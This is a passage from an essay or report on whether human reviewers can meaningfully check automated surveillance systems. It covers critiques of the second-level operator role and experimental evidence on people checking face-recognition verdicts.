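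Finally, the mistakes that the second stage catches have to be easy to correct, and the ones it lets through must not do too much harm. An operator can dismiss an alert about a puddle in a few seconds. Approving a false alert about a bag can close part of a station. SNCF already sets up a security cordon around some 14,000 abandoned objects a year. Macnish compares an operator whose approval sends an officer to talk to someone with one whose approval fires a remote-controlled gun. The officer can still discover the mistake by asking a few questions, but nobody can correct it after the gun has fired.

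## The case against the second-level role

Macnish's case for partial automation relies on a person to correct many of the software's errors. Some critics object that this person is responsible for the decision but lacks the means to make it well. Others object that the software has done the decisive sorting before the person sees anything. Either objection can hold without the other. Even if the software picks people out by a fair rule, an officer may have only three seconds to judge each alert. If the rule is unfair, an officer with plenty of time, training and authority still judges only the people it picks out.

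### The monitor's impossible task

The worry that people are given responsibility without the means to exercise it is older than smart cameras. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants, noted that designers often consider operators unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Typically, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails.

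People are bad at watching for rare signals over long periods, as Mackworth's experiments showed. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but Bainbridge pointed out that somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice. Operators who ran plants by hand might also come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this, and is probably facing an unusual problem.

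The second-level role also has a logical problem. A plant uses a computer to make decisions because the computer is faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore can't check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make these decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to reject them. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

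The case against the second-level role applies much more to some surveillance systems than to others, depending on whether the person can check the answer independently. A guard who opens a flagged bag can see what is in it, and a French railway operator can tell a puddle from a suitcase. But the border guard in the iBorderCtrl project received a risk score based partly on tiny facial movements. The guard couldn't repeat that analysis and could only consider whether the traveller seemed honest, which is the judgement the software was meant to improve on. Face recognition is in between, because an officer can compare two faces but mostly sees pairs that look alike.

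Bainbridge's argument also counts against two of Macnish's suggestions. Macnish thought better software would strengthen the case for blinkered operators, who see only what it selects. But those operators would get the least practice at noticing anything else, and would be least able to cope if the software failed. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Macnish also suggested keeping some false alerts so that operators stay careful. Bainbridge considered it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system.

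Training may not fully solve the problem either. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) uses "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse, and applies the term to the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation. For example, a control room might respond to a missed threat by giving operators a longer checklist, which leaves them less time to look at each picture.

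### The trap of dividing tasks by strengths

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better in air traffic control. He judged machines better at routine, repetitive tasks and people better at improvising. Engineers call this approach MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". Macnish divides the work in a similar way, with tireless software filtering and perceptive people deciding.

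The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that regulators fall into a trap when they assume that combining people and machines adds up their strengths. They accept that people and machines have different strengths, but argue that the combination can just as easily add up their weaknesses. Human slowness can hold up a fast system and human bias can make a consistent one inconsistent, while the machine's speed can leave the person no time to consider the circumstances.

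One of their examples is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither of the two helmsmen saw it was the wrong station. A list of what people and machines do well would not have revealed this problem, which arose from how control passed between them.

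Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators should first decide what role the person should serve. They identify nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, treating people with dignity, slowing things down, taking responsibility and keeping a person employed. These roles have different requirements. An officer can slow down police stops by taking time over each alert. To correct errors, the officer also needs a way to tell right alerts from wrong ones. An officer who takes responsibility for the outcome should have had the power, information, judgement and time to change it. Until regulators choose a role, no one can judge whether the officer is fulfilling it.

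This argument is against adding a person to a surveillance system and assuming that this solves the problem. It is compatible with a well-designed second-level role. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should make decisions, and they cite railways and nuclear reactors as examples of successful regulation of the whole system.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly absorb blame, but in doing so they protect the technology. A moral crumple zone exists when responsibility falls on somebody who had only limited control over what the system did.

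At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, but newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that blaming them drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

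Operators are not always blamed. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of a malfunction had been patients' pain. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is publicized immediately and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

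A wrongful arrest can easily meet both conditions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes how Detroit police arrested a black man because of an incorrect face-recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers for following an inappropriate process. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because the chief and the vendors had chosen to use a poorly tested system, known to have low accuracy on black faces, in the large US city with the highest share of black residents.

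Green also accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. That makes Detroit a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than Three Mile Island, since the detective had time to look for other evidence before the arrest. An officer who has ten seconds to compare two faces on a phone has a much better excuse. But a police force can't fairly put all the blame on either officer if it buys a system that is usually wrong and then relies on its staff to catch every mistake.

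### How a human check can justify a bad system

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made without human involvement, 14 emphasised that people keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most research shows people can't do the checking these policies expect. If so, the policies give officials a false sense of security and help them adopt systems they would otherwise reject.

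Green's best example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the software, so it required judges to use their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may only support sentences judges would pass anyway. To improve sentences, the score has to change some of them, and then its errors can affect sentences too.

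A police force that calls face-recognition alerts mere suggestions faces the same problem. The alerts are useful only because officers stop people they would otherwise have let pass, so the force can't dismiss concerns about wrong alerts by pointing out that an officer makes the final decision. Checking can still help, since an officer can follow some suggestions and reject others.

An obvious reply is that a weak check is better than none. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan computer system that looked for fraud in unemployment benefits. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires, often to online mailboxes people didn't check, charged those who didn't answer, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case.

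Without a reviewer, 7 findings were right for every 93 that were wrong. With one, the ratio was 56 to 44, so the odds of a finding being right were about 17 times better. Unless the state assigned cases to reviewers at random, part of the improvement may come from which cases were reviewed. A benefits reviewer also probably has more time than an officer watching a crowd. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that human review never helps, though they also show that a system with review can be wrong nearly half the time.

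Whether the reply succeeds depends on what would have happened without the check. In the earlier example of a million passers-by, the laxer checker rejects 20 of the 100 false alerts, so 20 fewer innocent people face a police stop than with the same cameras and no checker. But if the city would have refused to allow the cameras without the promise of a human check, the alternative was no cameras, and the promise has led officers to act on 80 false alerts and about 40 correct ones. Green's argument depends on this second comparison. Researchers could test whether that comparison applies by finding out what officials would have done if nobody had offered them human oversight.

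Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The agency could start using the system only after the public had reviewed and approved its reasons. Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove the person or stop using algorithms.

### Is there a loop to be in?

Companies and regulators often describe the second-level decision-maker as a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that most decision systems now in use have no loop. The phrase makes sense for a remotely controlled robot, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, and the sensors register what the motors did. A person can be part of that loop. But a decision system takes in information from many sources and produces an outcome that doesn't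 normally feed back to them.

Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. In their view, the phrase suggests safety but doesn't specify what the person sees, when they can intervene, or whether intervening makes any difference.

Some surveillance involves real loops. An operator who turns a camera towards somebody sees a new picture and can turn it again. The EU's SAMURAI project used operators' answers to retrain its software. Wilson and colleagues accept that software can learn from people in a loop, but say this kind of loop isn't designed for oversight and that such systems are far from ready for important decisions.

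Their objection is mainly to the phrase. An officer can reject a false match even if the rejection doesn't change the software, just as a proofreader can catch mistakes without being in a loop with the author. But if nobody records why officers reject alerts and tells whoever maintains the system, the software can flag the same innocent person again the next day.

### Choosing what counts as suspicious

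The argument so far concerns what a person can do with an alert. The other objection is to how the software selects people, and it would still apply if an attentive expert reviewed every alert.

Software that looks for suspicious behaviour needs examples or rules that define it. Computer scientists call these reference answers "ground truth". The social scientist Musik (2011), in *The thinking eye is only half the story*, observed how people produced ground truth for an Austrian project to detect robbers scouting out bank branches. The project's partners included a bank, computer scientists and the Federal Criminal Police Office.

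The security experts from the bank and the police assumed that scouts would stand out and would give up on a branch if somebody spoke to them. The partners agreed on signs that included lingering in the foyer without using a machine, spending unusually long at a machine, and dealing with a member of staff for a long time. They had no accurate information about how scouts behave. They chose these signs because people had mentioned them as possible indications and software could measure them.

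Musik then studied ordinary customers. The 236 people stayed in the foyer for just over three minutes on average. Thirty-eight stayed for more than five minutes and ten for more than ten minutes, all for ordinary reasons, such as a queue, trouble with a machine or a transfer form to fill in. Another 17 people did none of the usual things. Almost half of them were accompanying somebody, and most of the rest looked in, saw the queue and left.

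Musik's figures for Vienna show how badly a rule based on length of visit would work. The city had 512 branches with an estimated 70 million visits a year, and 63 bank robberies in 2008. If 10 in 236 visitors stay for more than ten minutes, a rule that flagged them would produce about 3 million alerts a year, or 5,800 per branch. Even if each robbery followed one scouting visit and the rule caught all 63, only about one alert in 47,000 would be right.

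Musik reports that many scouts behave like ordinary customers or are customers. A guard could dismiss an alert about a customer filling in a transfer form at a glance, but would get no alert about a scout who used the cash machine and left after two minutes. Customers who knew about the system might also feel they had to hurry, so the average length of a visit would become a standard they had to meet.

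Musik also interviewed researchers who were teaching software to recognise emotions in faces. Some used pictures of people posing extreme expressions in a laboratory, which experts in a system for coding facial movements had labelled. Others collected pictures from databases, the internet and television, which computer scientists and students labelled using their everyday knowledge. So when software labels a face as afraid, the operator can't tell from the label whether the face resembles an actor's exaggerated fear or faces that students thought looked afraid.

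The people under surveillance usually know even less. In *Computers and the Ability to See*, Musik (2014) imagines a pub where a sensor above the door counts drunk customers for the public health office. Nobody tells the landlord how it recognises them, and a regular guesses that it looks for people who walk out in wiggly lines. If so, it would also count a sober person with a bad knee. But customers can't challenge the rule because they have no way to check whether the guess is right.

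Musik thinks that operators who understand the ground truth and the thresholds can handle false alerts better. On this view, the software requires more skill from operators and is unlikely to reduce their number. This reasonably answers the fear that operators will become button-pushers, but it doesn't answer the problem of scouts who look like customers.

### Social sorting and rules that don't bend

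The sociologist David Lyon uses the term "social sorting" for surveillance that puts people into categories so that organisations can treat them differently. Automatic passport gates are a simple example. In many countries, only certain nationalities may use them, so the government has sorted travellers into two queues before any camera scans a face. The officer at the end of the longer queue can treat each traveller fairly, but that does not make the queue shorter.

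Stephen Graham and David Wood applied this idea to automated systems in *Digitizing Surveillance* (2003). Musik quotes them as saying that writing the code is now the only part of the process "completely open to human discretion and shaping". The programmers may be far from where the system will run and know little about the people there. Graham and Wood also warned that such systems could fix people's identities as deviant or criminal.

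Graham and Wood's claim about discretion is too strong for systems in which an officer can reject an alert. But a programmer's decision to treat ten minutes in a foyer as suspicious affects every customer of every branch that installs the software.

Michalis Lianos and Mary Douglas made a related argument in *Dangerization and the End of Deviance* (2000) about places where machines control access, such as a door that opens for a valid card. A doorman might listen to somebody who has forgotten their card, but the door can only open or stay shut, so nobody can negotiate with it. Macnish's example of the homeless person at the ticket barrier illustrates the same difficulty.

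A second-level decision-maker is supposed to restore the chance to negotiate, and at a passport gate this often works. A refused traveller can explain to the officer that they have lost weight or had surgery since the passport photo. But the conversation starts only after the machine has refused them, so they must overcome a suspicion that other travellers don't face. On a street with face recognition, an innocent person can explain who they are only after an officer has decided to approach them.

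A fixed rule also has advantages, particularly for people who tend to do badly in negotiations. A doorman who listens to one visitor may turn away another because of their accent or skin colour. A fixed rule about unattended bags would have spared some of the black people whom Norris and Armstrong saw operators watch for no obvious reason. So removing discretion helps some people and harms others, depending on how the people who had that discretion treated them.

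### The people nobody reviews

A fair person at the second stage can't correct unequal selection at the first. Suppose two groups of the same size each include 100 shoplifters, but the software is much better at recognising how people in group A steal. An unprejudiced operator acts on 90% of the correct alerts about each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifters | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the software | 60 | 20 |
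| Operator acts on | 54 | 18 |
| Never reviewed | 40 | 80 |

Shoplifters in group A are three times as likely to get caught as those in group B, both before and after the operator's decision. If the software finds a share *h* of the shoplifters in each group and the operator acts on a share *k* of the correct alerts, the ratio between the groups is

*h*ₐ*k* / *h*ᵦ*k* = *h*ₐ / *h*ᵦ.

Because the operator treats alerts about both groups equally, the operator's share cancels out when the groups are compared. An inspector who examined only the alerts would see this equal treatment and could easily conclude that the system was fair. To judge whether it was, the inspector would also need to look at the people the software had ignored.

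Not being selected can also harm people, such as a passenger who collapses in a station where the software looks only for fights and abandoned bags.

Defenders of automation can reply that code is easier to examine than a person. A tester can run the same software on thousands of recordings and compare its results for different groups. Macnish noted that one update can correct a fault everywhere. By contrast, Norris and Armstrong had to sit with human operators to learn whom they watched.

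This is a good reply where testers know the right answers. They can put volunteers' photographs on a test watchlist, send the volunteers past the camera and count how many the software misses in each group. Checking people at random would find few missed targets. In the example of a million passers-by, the software misses five wanted people, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged faces would contain, on average, 0.05 of them.

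The Austrian bank project couldn't have tested its rule like this, because nobody knew what a real scout looked like. Actors could have lingered in the foyer, but that would only have shown that the software could detect lingering. Auditing therefore answers the objection about prior sorting much better for face recognition than for suspicious behaviour. It also requires the owner to give testers access and to act on what they find.

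### The case for a ban

Green makes police face recognition an exception to the proposal for institutional review, and argues that only a ban would remedy its harms. Green notes that several US jurisdictions have introduced bans and that Amnesty International, European Digital Rights and Fight for the Future have called for them. In June 2021, Amnesty, European Digital Rights and other groups published an open letter with more than 170 signatories, calling for a worldwide ban on biometric recognition in public places where it enables mass or discriminatory surveillance.

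These campaigners argue that the technology lets governments identify and follow people wherever they go, which threatens privacy, discourages protest and does most harm to groups that already face discrimination. They conclude that the technology can't be made acceptable, because no technical or legal safeguard could fully remove that threat.

The second-level decision-maker is largely irrelevant to this argument. In the example of a million passers-by, officers see 145 alerts. The software has also scanned the faces of the other 999,855 people, most of whom gave the police no reason to look for them. An officer who judged every alert perfectly would not help them. Deleting their data immediately would reduce the risk of tracking, but they would still have to trust the police to delete it and not to add more names to the watchlist.

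A ban has drawbacks too. Police would lose the software's help in finding wanted people, some of whom may be dangerous. They would also have to rely on older methods, including letting officers decide for themselves who looks suspicious. Someone who accepts the campaigners' worries might still prefer a short watchlist limited to serious crimes, with cameras in a few places for a few hours. Campaigners answer that the same equipment could later be used with a longer list, and that a ban is easier to enforce than a limit that officials can gradually relax.

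Evidence could settle parts of this dispute. Researchers can find out how many false alerts officers reject, whether the software misses people from some groups more often, and whom organisations punish after a mistake. They can also study whether people stay away from protests where they expect face recognition, and whether police forces expand their watchlists over time. No experiment can establish whether it is wrong to scan somebody's face without suspicion if the police delete the result immediately and nobody sees it.

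Better software would also weaken the argument for a ban based on wrongful stops, because errors would become rarer, but it would strengthen the argument based on tracking, because accurate software follows people more reliably.

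## Do human checkers catch the machine's mistakes?

A second check improves a system's alerts only if the checker rejects a larger share of the false ones than of the true ones. Psychologists have measured these shares mostly by showing people two photographs of faces and asking whether both show the same person. This is easy with friends and celebrities but hard with strangers. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that people typically get 20 to 30% of these judgements about strangers wrong, even in favourable conditions.

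### Passport officers and lists of lookalikes

To catch people applying for a second passport under another name, the Australian Passport Office used software that compared each new photograph with those of existing passport holders and listed the most similar faces. An officer then checked whether the applicant was on the list. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this, using real passport photographs and lists of eight faces that the software had picked from more than a million.

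Half of the 180 lists contained an older photograph of the applicant, and participants had 18 seconds for each list. The 24 officers who reviewed such lists in their daily work answered correctly on 48.1% of the test lists, and 48 untrained people did so on 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners, who study suspected fraud cases in detail, reached 69.1%. Answering "not on the list" every time would have scored 50% but would never have caught a fraud.

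The software makes this task harder. It can find eight people among a million who closely resemble almost anyone, and the officer sees only those eight. In an older test, where researchers chose the lookalikes from a much smaller group, participants were wrong about 30% of the time. Some of the difference comes from ageing, since an applicant's two passport photographs were typically taken six to ten years apart.

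Officers with many years of service did no better than new ones. The earlier study *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found the same among officers who compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs, which showed somebody else.

### How the machine's verdict changes the checker's

The passport software only made a list, but a border gate or a police alert also gives the human checker a verdict. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) tested the effect of such verdicts on three groups of 30 students. Each student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. A label next to each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two groups, 60% of the labels were right, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved.

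The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels and the second to check them carefully. The third group had the same instructions as the second but saw no wrong labels until the last third of the test. The table shows how much lower accuracy was, in percentage points, when the label was wrong than when it was right.

| | Pairs of the same person | Pairs of different people |
|---|---|---|
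| Ignore the labels | 9 | 8 |
| Check the labels | 18 | 22 |
| Check the labels, after a long run without wrong ones | 25 | 39 |

Even people who tried to ignore the labels followed them to some extent, and a run of reliable labels seems to have made this worse. The 39-point figure is a rough estimate, because each student in that group saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people.

Fysh and Bindemann suspected that people who relied on the labels paid less attention to the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this explanation with 376 volunteers. They used signal detection theory, which separates two things that affect a person's answers. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The criterion is how alike two faces have to look before the person answers "same", much like a machine's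 threshold.

Each pair was labelled "same" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the other half. The labels had no clear effect on sensitivity (how well volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs), but they moved the criterion, so volunteers needed less evidence to agree with the label. Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the non-matching pairs when the label read "same", 17% when it read "different" and 19% when there was no label. Telling people to look carefully may therefore not be enough.

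Labels that supposedly came from a person had the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement (18%) than a computer's (8%). A verdict's influence also depends on how hard the faces are to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, 2022).

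### Why people miss rare targets

Most experiments use equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs of faces, but very few travellers carry somebody else's passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of non-matching pairs when these made up half of the total, and nearly 50% when they made up only 10%.

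Tiredness and boredom explain some misses of this kind, but a perfectly alert person would also miss more. Suppose an officer sees a difference between a traveller and a passport photo. The officer can ask how many times likelier such a difference would be with an impostor than with the real owner. In signal detection theory, the best policy is to stop the traveller if this number is above

*β* = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*),

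where *p* is the share of impostors, *F* the cost of stopping a genuine traveller and *M* the cost of missing an impostor. If the two costs are equal and half of the travellers are impostors, *β* is 1. If one traveller in ten is an impostor, *β* is 9, so the officer should demand much stronger evidence.

For an officer with a sensitivity of 1.5 on the theory's usual scale, that change raises the share of missed impostors from 23% to 76%. It lowers the share of genuine travellers wrongly stopped from 23% to about 1%, and the officer's total error rate from 23% to 9%. An officer who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss most impostors. To keep *β* at 1, the officer would have to treat a missed impostor as nine times as bad as a wrongly stopped traveller.

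A machine that filters first can reduce this problem. In the earlier example, only 50 of a million passers-by are wanted, but 45 of the 145 alerts are about them, so wanted people are no longer rare among the cases the officer checks.

The supervisor of a passport gate has the opposite problem, because the gate's mistakes are so rare. Fysh and Bindemann cite an estimate by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that gates wrongly accept 0.1% of impostors. If one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, a gate with that error rate will wrongly accept about one impostor in every 10 million travellers. Better software makes these mistakes even rarer, so supervisors have even less reason to expect one.

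### False matches from current software

The most direct recent test of people as second-level decision-makers used the mistakes of four commercial face-recognition algorithms. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran millions of comparisons between passport-style photographs of different people and collected pairs that each algorithm would accept as the same person. They then showed 801 untrained volunteers nine of these false matches and three true ones, without mentioning any verdict.

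The volunteers rejected about 91% of the false matches that passed only looser thresholds, where the software wrongly accepts between one pair in 1,000 and one in 10,000. They rejected 79% of those that also passed a stricter threshold, where it wrongly accepts between one pair in 100,000 and one in a million. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the pairs it wrongly accepts also look more alike to people.

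The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. Their checking would therefore multiply the ratio of true to false alerts by about 7.9 (0.67/0.085) for the easier false matches and about 3.2 (0.67/0.21) for the harder ones.

Applied to the million passers-by, the factor of 3.2 has the following effect.

| | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 45 | 100 | 31% |
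| With a checker like these volunteers | 30 | 21 | 59% |

The checker spares 79 innocent people a stop but lets 15 wanted people go. This may well be a good trade if the watchlist includes people with unpaid fines, but a bad one if it consists of people planning an attack.

People may do better with an ordinary alert than these figures suggest, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest pairs in each range. But the task was easier than police work in other ways. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the volunteers had unlimited time and had not seen an alert reporting a possible match. Since most pairs showed different people, volunteers may also have become more inclined to answer "different".

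If software compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 1,000 wanted faces and wrongly flags 0.01% of passers-by, it makes about one false match in 10 million comparisons. That is stricter than any setting in the experiment, and Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse at such settings.

### Do people and machines do better together?

A person and a machine can do better together than either does alone if the person corrects the machine's errors and otherwise accepts its verdicts. In most experiments, people correct too few of the errors and overrule too many of the correct verdicts.

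Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated system's verdict and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. The verdicts raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, far below what they would have scored by copying every verdict. Participants overruled many correct verdicts, and when the system was wrong, some abandoned a correct first answer to agree with it.

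Time pressure made the system's help more valuable because people's first answers were worse. It did not clearly make people accept more of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each speed, which is too few for a good test.

People still make mistakes when they are told that the system helping them is almost perfect. Mueller and colleagues used software that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs, and told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in similar tests. The software's verdicts helped, but none of the 110 participants in the two experiments got every pair right.

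Hua and colleagues cite baggage-screening research in which people with an automated aid did worse than the aid alone. In another study they cite, time pressure worsened the performance of screeners who worked unaided but not of those who had an aid.

Overall accuracy isn't always the right measure of a checker, since it counts every error equally. Unlike the machine, the checker in the table above dismisses some true alerts, but it also prevents most of the wrongful stops. A police force could reasonably want that checker even if the machine were more accurate overall. Lower overall accuracy may also be tolerable at a passport gate, where an officer who wrongly doubts a traveller the machine accepted causes only a short delay.

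Combining a person's and a machine's ratings with a formula has given more accurate results than either achieved alone, when neither saw the other's answer. According to Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Phillips and colleagues achieved perfect accuracy by combining one forensic examiner's judgements with an algorithm's. This works because the two make different mistakes, and a confident judgement from one can outweigh a hesitant error by the other. But the person is then no longer a second-level decision-maker, because the formula determines the final decision.

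### How much of the decision is the person's?

A person who approves everything contributes nothing to the outcome, even if the rules make that person responsible for it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, express the person's contribution as a number between 0 and 1:

responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

*X* is the person's decision and *Y* is the machine's verdict. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the decision, a standard measure of how uncertain it is when one knows only how often the person chooses each option. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains when one also knows the machine's verdict. The person's responsibility is 0 if the verdict always determines the decision, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the decision is unrelated to the verdict.

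Suppose a machine marks half of all bags red and half green, and a guard follows it 90% of the time for each colour. Before anyone knows the colour, the guard's decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. Once the colour is known, the uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits,

so the guard's responsibility is 47%. If the guard followed the machine 99% of the time, it would be 8%.

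For a blinkered operator, the calculation should include the people the machine never flagged. In the original example of a million passers-by, the checker who rejects 80% of the false alerts has a responsibility of about 15%, and the one who rejects 20% has about 5%. Both figures are low because the machine alone decides about nearly everyone.

The measure shows who determined the outcome, not whether the outcome was good, so it can't be used to decide who deserves blame. A guard who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%, while a guard who searched every bag and found that the machine was always right would score zero.

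Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who had to pick out defective factory items, shown as rectangles of different heights. An automatic system marked each item red or green. The researchers made the task easier or harder by changing how much the heights of good and bad items overlapped. They then compared the students' actual responsibility with what it would have been if the students had made the best use of the system.

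| | Best possible use | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak system | 69% | 77% |
| Weak student, strong system | 12% | 46% |
| Strong student, weak system | 87% | 85% |
| Strong student, strong system | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard task and the strong system contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and did worse than the system would have done alone. They overestimated their own ability. This is the opposite of automation bias, and is consistent with Hua's participants overruling many correct verdicts.

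The students also rated how much they had contributed. Their average ratings closely followed their actual contributions, but depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had done. An operator who thinks a system is excellent may therefore feel less responsible for its results, even if they often overrule it.

A second experiment, with 30 students, is relevant to Macnish's suggestion that some false alerts could keep operators careful. The researchers changed the strong system's threshold so that it caught almost every defective item but also marked 65% of the good ones red. The students' contribution rose from 43% to 85%, but their ability to tell good items from bad ones with the system's help fell by half, to about the level expected without it. The false alerts made the students rely on their own judgment, which was worse than the system's.

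### Hiding the verdict until the person has judged

If the software's verdict sways people, one possible remedy is to show it only after they have decided. Kokje and colleagues tested a version of this with 86 people and software that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, participants saw the verdict together with the faces. In another, they judged the faces first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The percentages below are calculated from the published breakdown of participants' answers.

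| | Verdict shown at once | Judge first |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors caught | 72% | 62% |
| Correct verdicts overruled | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

When people judged first and got the right answer, they kept it 84% of the time after the software contradicted them. But in about a quarter of the cases where the software was wrong, they had made the same mistake on their own, so they saw no disagreement and didn't look again.

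The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the method caught fewer of the software's errors. It might do better if people looked again at some of the cases where they and the software agreed. In Hua's experiment, participants also judged first, and some still changed their minds after seeing the software's wrong verdicts. The photographs had disappeared by then, so participants could not compare the faces again.

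Howard and colleagues suggest another arrangement for forensic work, in which an examiner decides independently and a third party combines that decision with the algorithm's result. This completely protects the examiner's judgement from the algorithm's influence. A forensic laboratory has time for this process, but it would usually take too long at a border gate.

Kokje and colleagues also let 80 other people choose whether to see the machine's verdict. They asked for it on 27% of the pairs, and seem to have done so mostly when they were unsure. They then tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

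### Scores and explanations

A system can also show its confidence as a similarity score. A score just above the threshold should make the checker more cautious than one far above it. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw a score were no more accurate overall than those who saw only "match" or "mismatch". But within the first 40 pairs, seeing only the verdict made people more inclined to answer "match", and so more likely to miss impostors. They also became as confident about borderline cases as about clear ones.

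Kokje and colleagues found no benefit from adding scores to the verdict, and people who asked for a score did worse when the verdict was correct. These findings may be compatible with Mueller's. Only 10% of Mueller's pairs showed different people, compared with half of Kokje's, so the risk of people drifting towards answering "match" was much greater in Mueller's experiments. Scores may be worth showing mainly where impostors are rare, as at a border.

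Explanations of the software's reasons have a mixed record. Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which such explanations helped, made no difference, or led people to rely more on wrong advice because the presence of an explanation inspired trust. In one face-matching study they cite, people did better when shown the software's simple verdict, but not when shown which parts of the face had influenced it.

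### Planted cases and better checkers

White and colleagues proposed in 2015 that passport offices insert known matches into the lists their officers review, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images. The planted cases would help measure errors and make matches less rare. They did not test the proposal, and the closest evidence from face matching is indirect. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, people who saw wrong labels from the start resisted them somewhat better than people who saw them only at the end, but the difference could be due to chance.

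There is better evidence for selecting people who are good at the task. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85% on the lists of lookalikes, and other research has found that such differences are stable from one test to the next. An organisation could therefore test applicants and hire those who do well. Mueller and colleagues also found that people who were better without the software tended to make better use of it.

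But selecting skilled examiners has limits. The seven Australian examiners were much less likely than their colleagues to pick the wrong face, but about as likely to miss an applicant who was on the list. They would have caused fewer investigations of innocent people but overlooked about as many frauds. Their advantage could also come from training and feedback rather than talent.

Organisations can also choose software whose mistakes people can spot. Edakoth and colleagues tested four algorithms with comparable error rates, but volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some as from others. Buyers who look only at accuracy figures would miss this difference.

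### From the laboratory to the checkpoint

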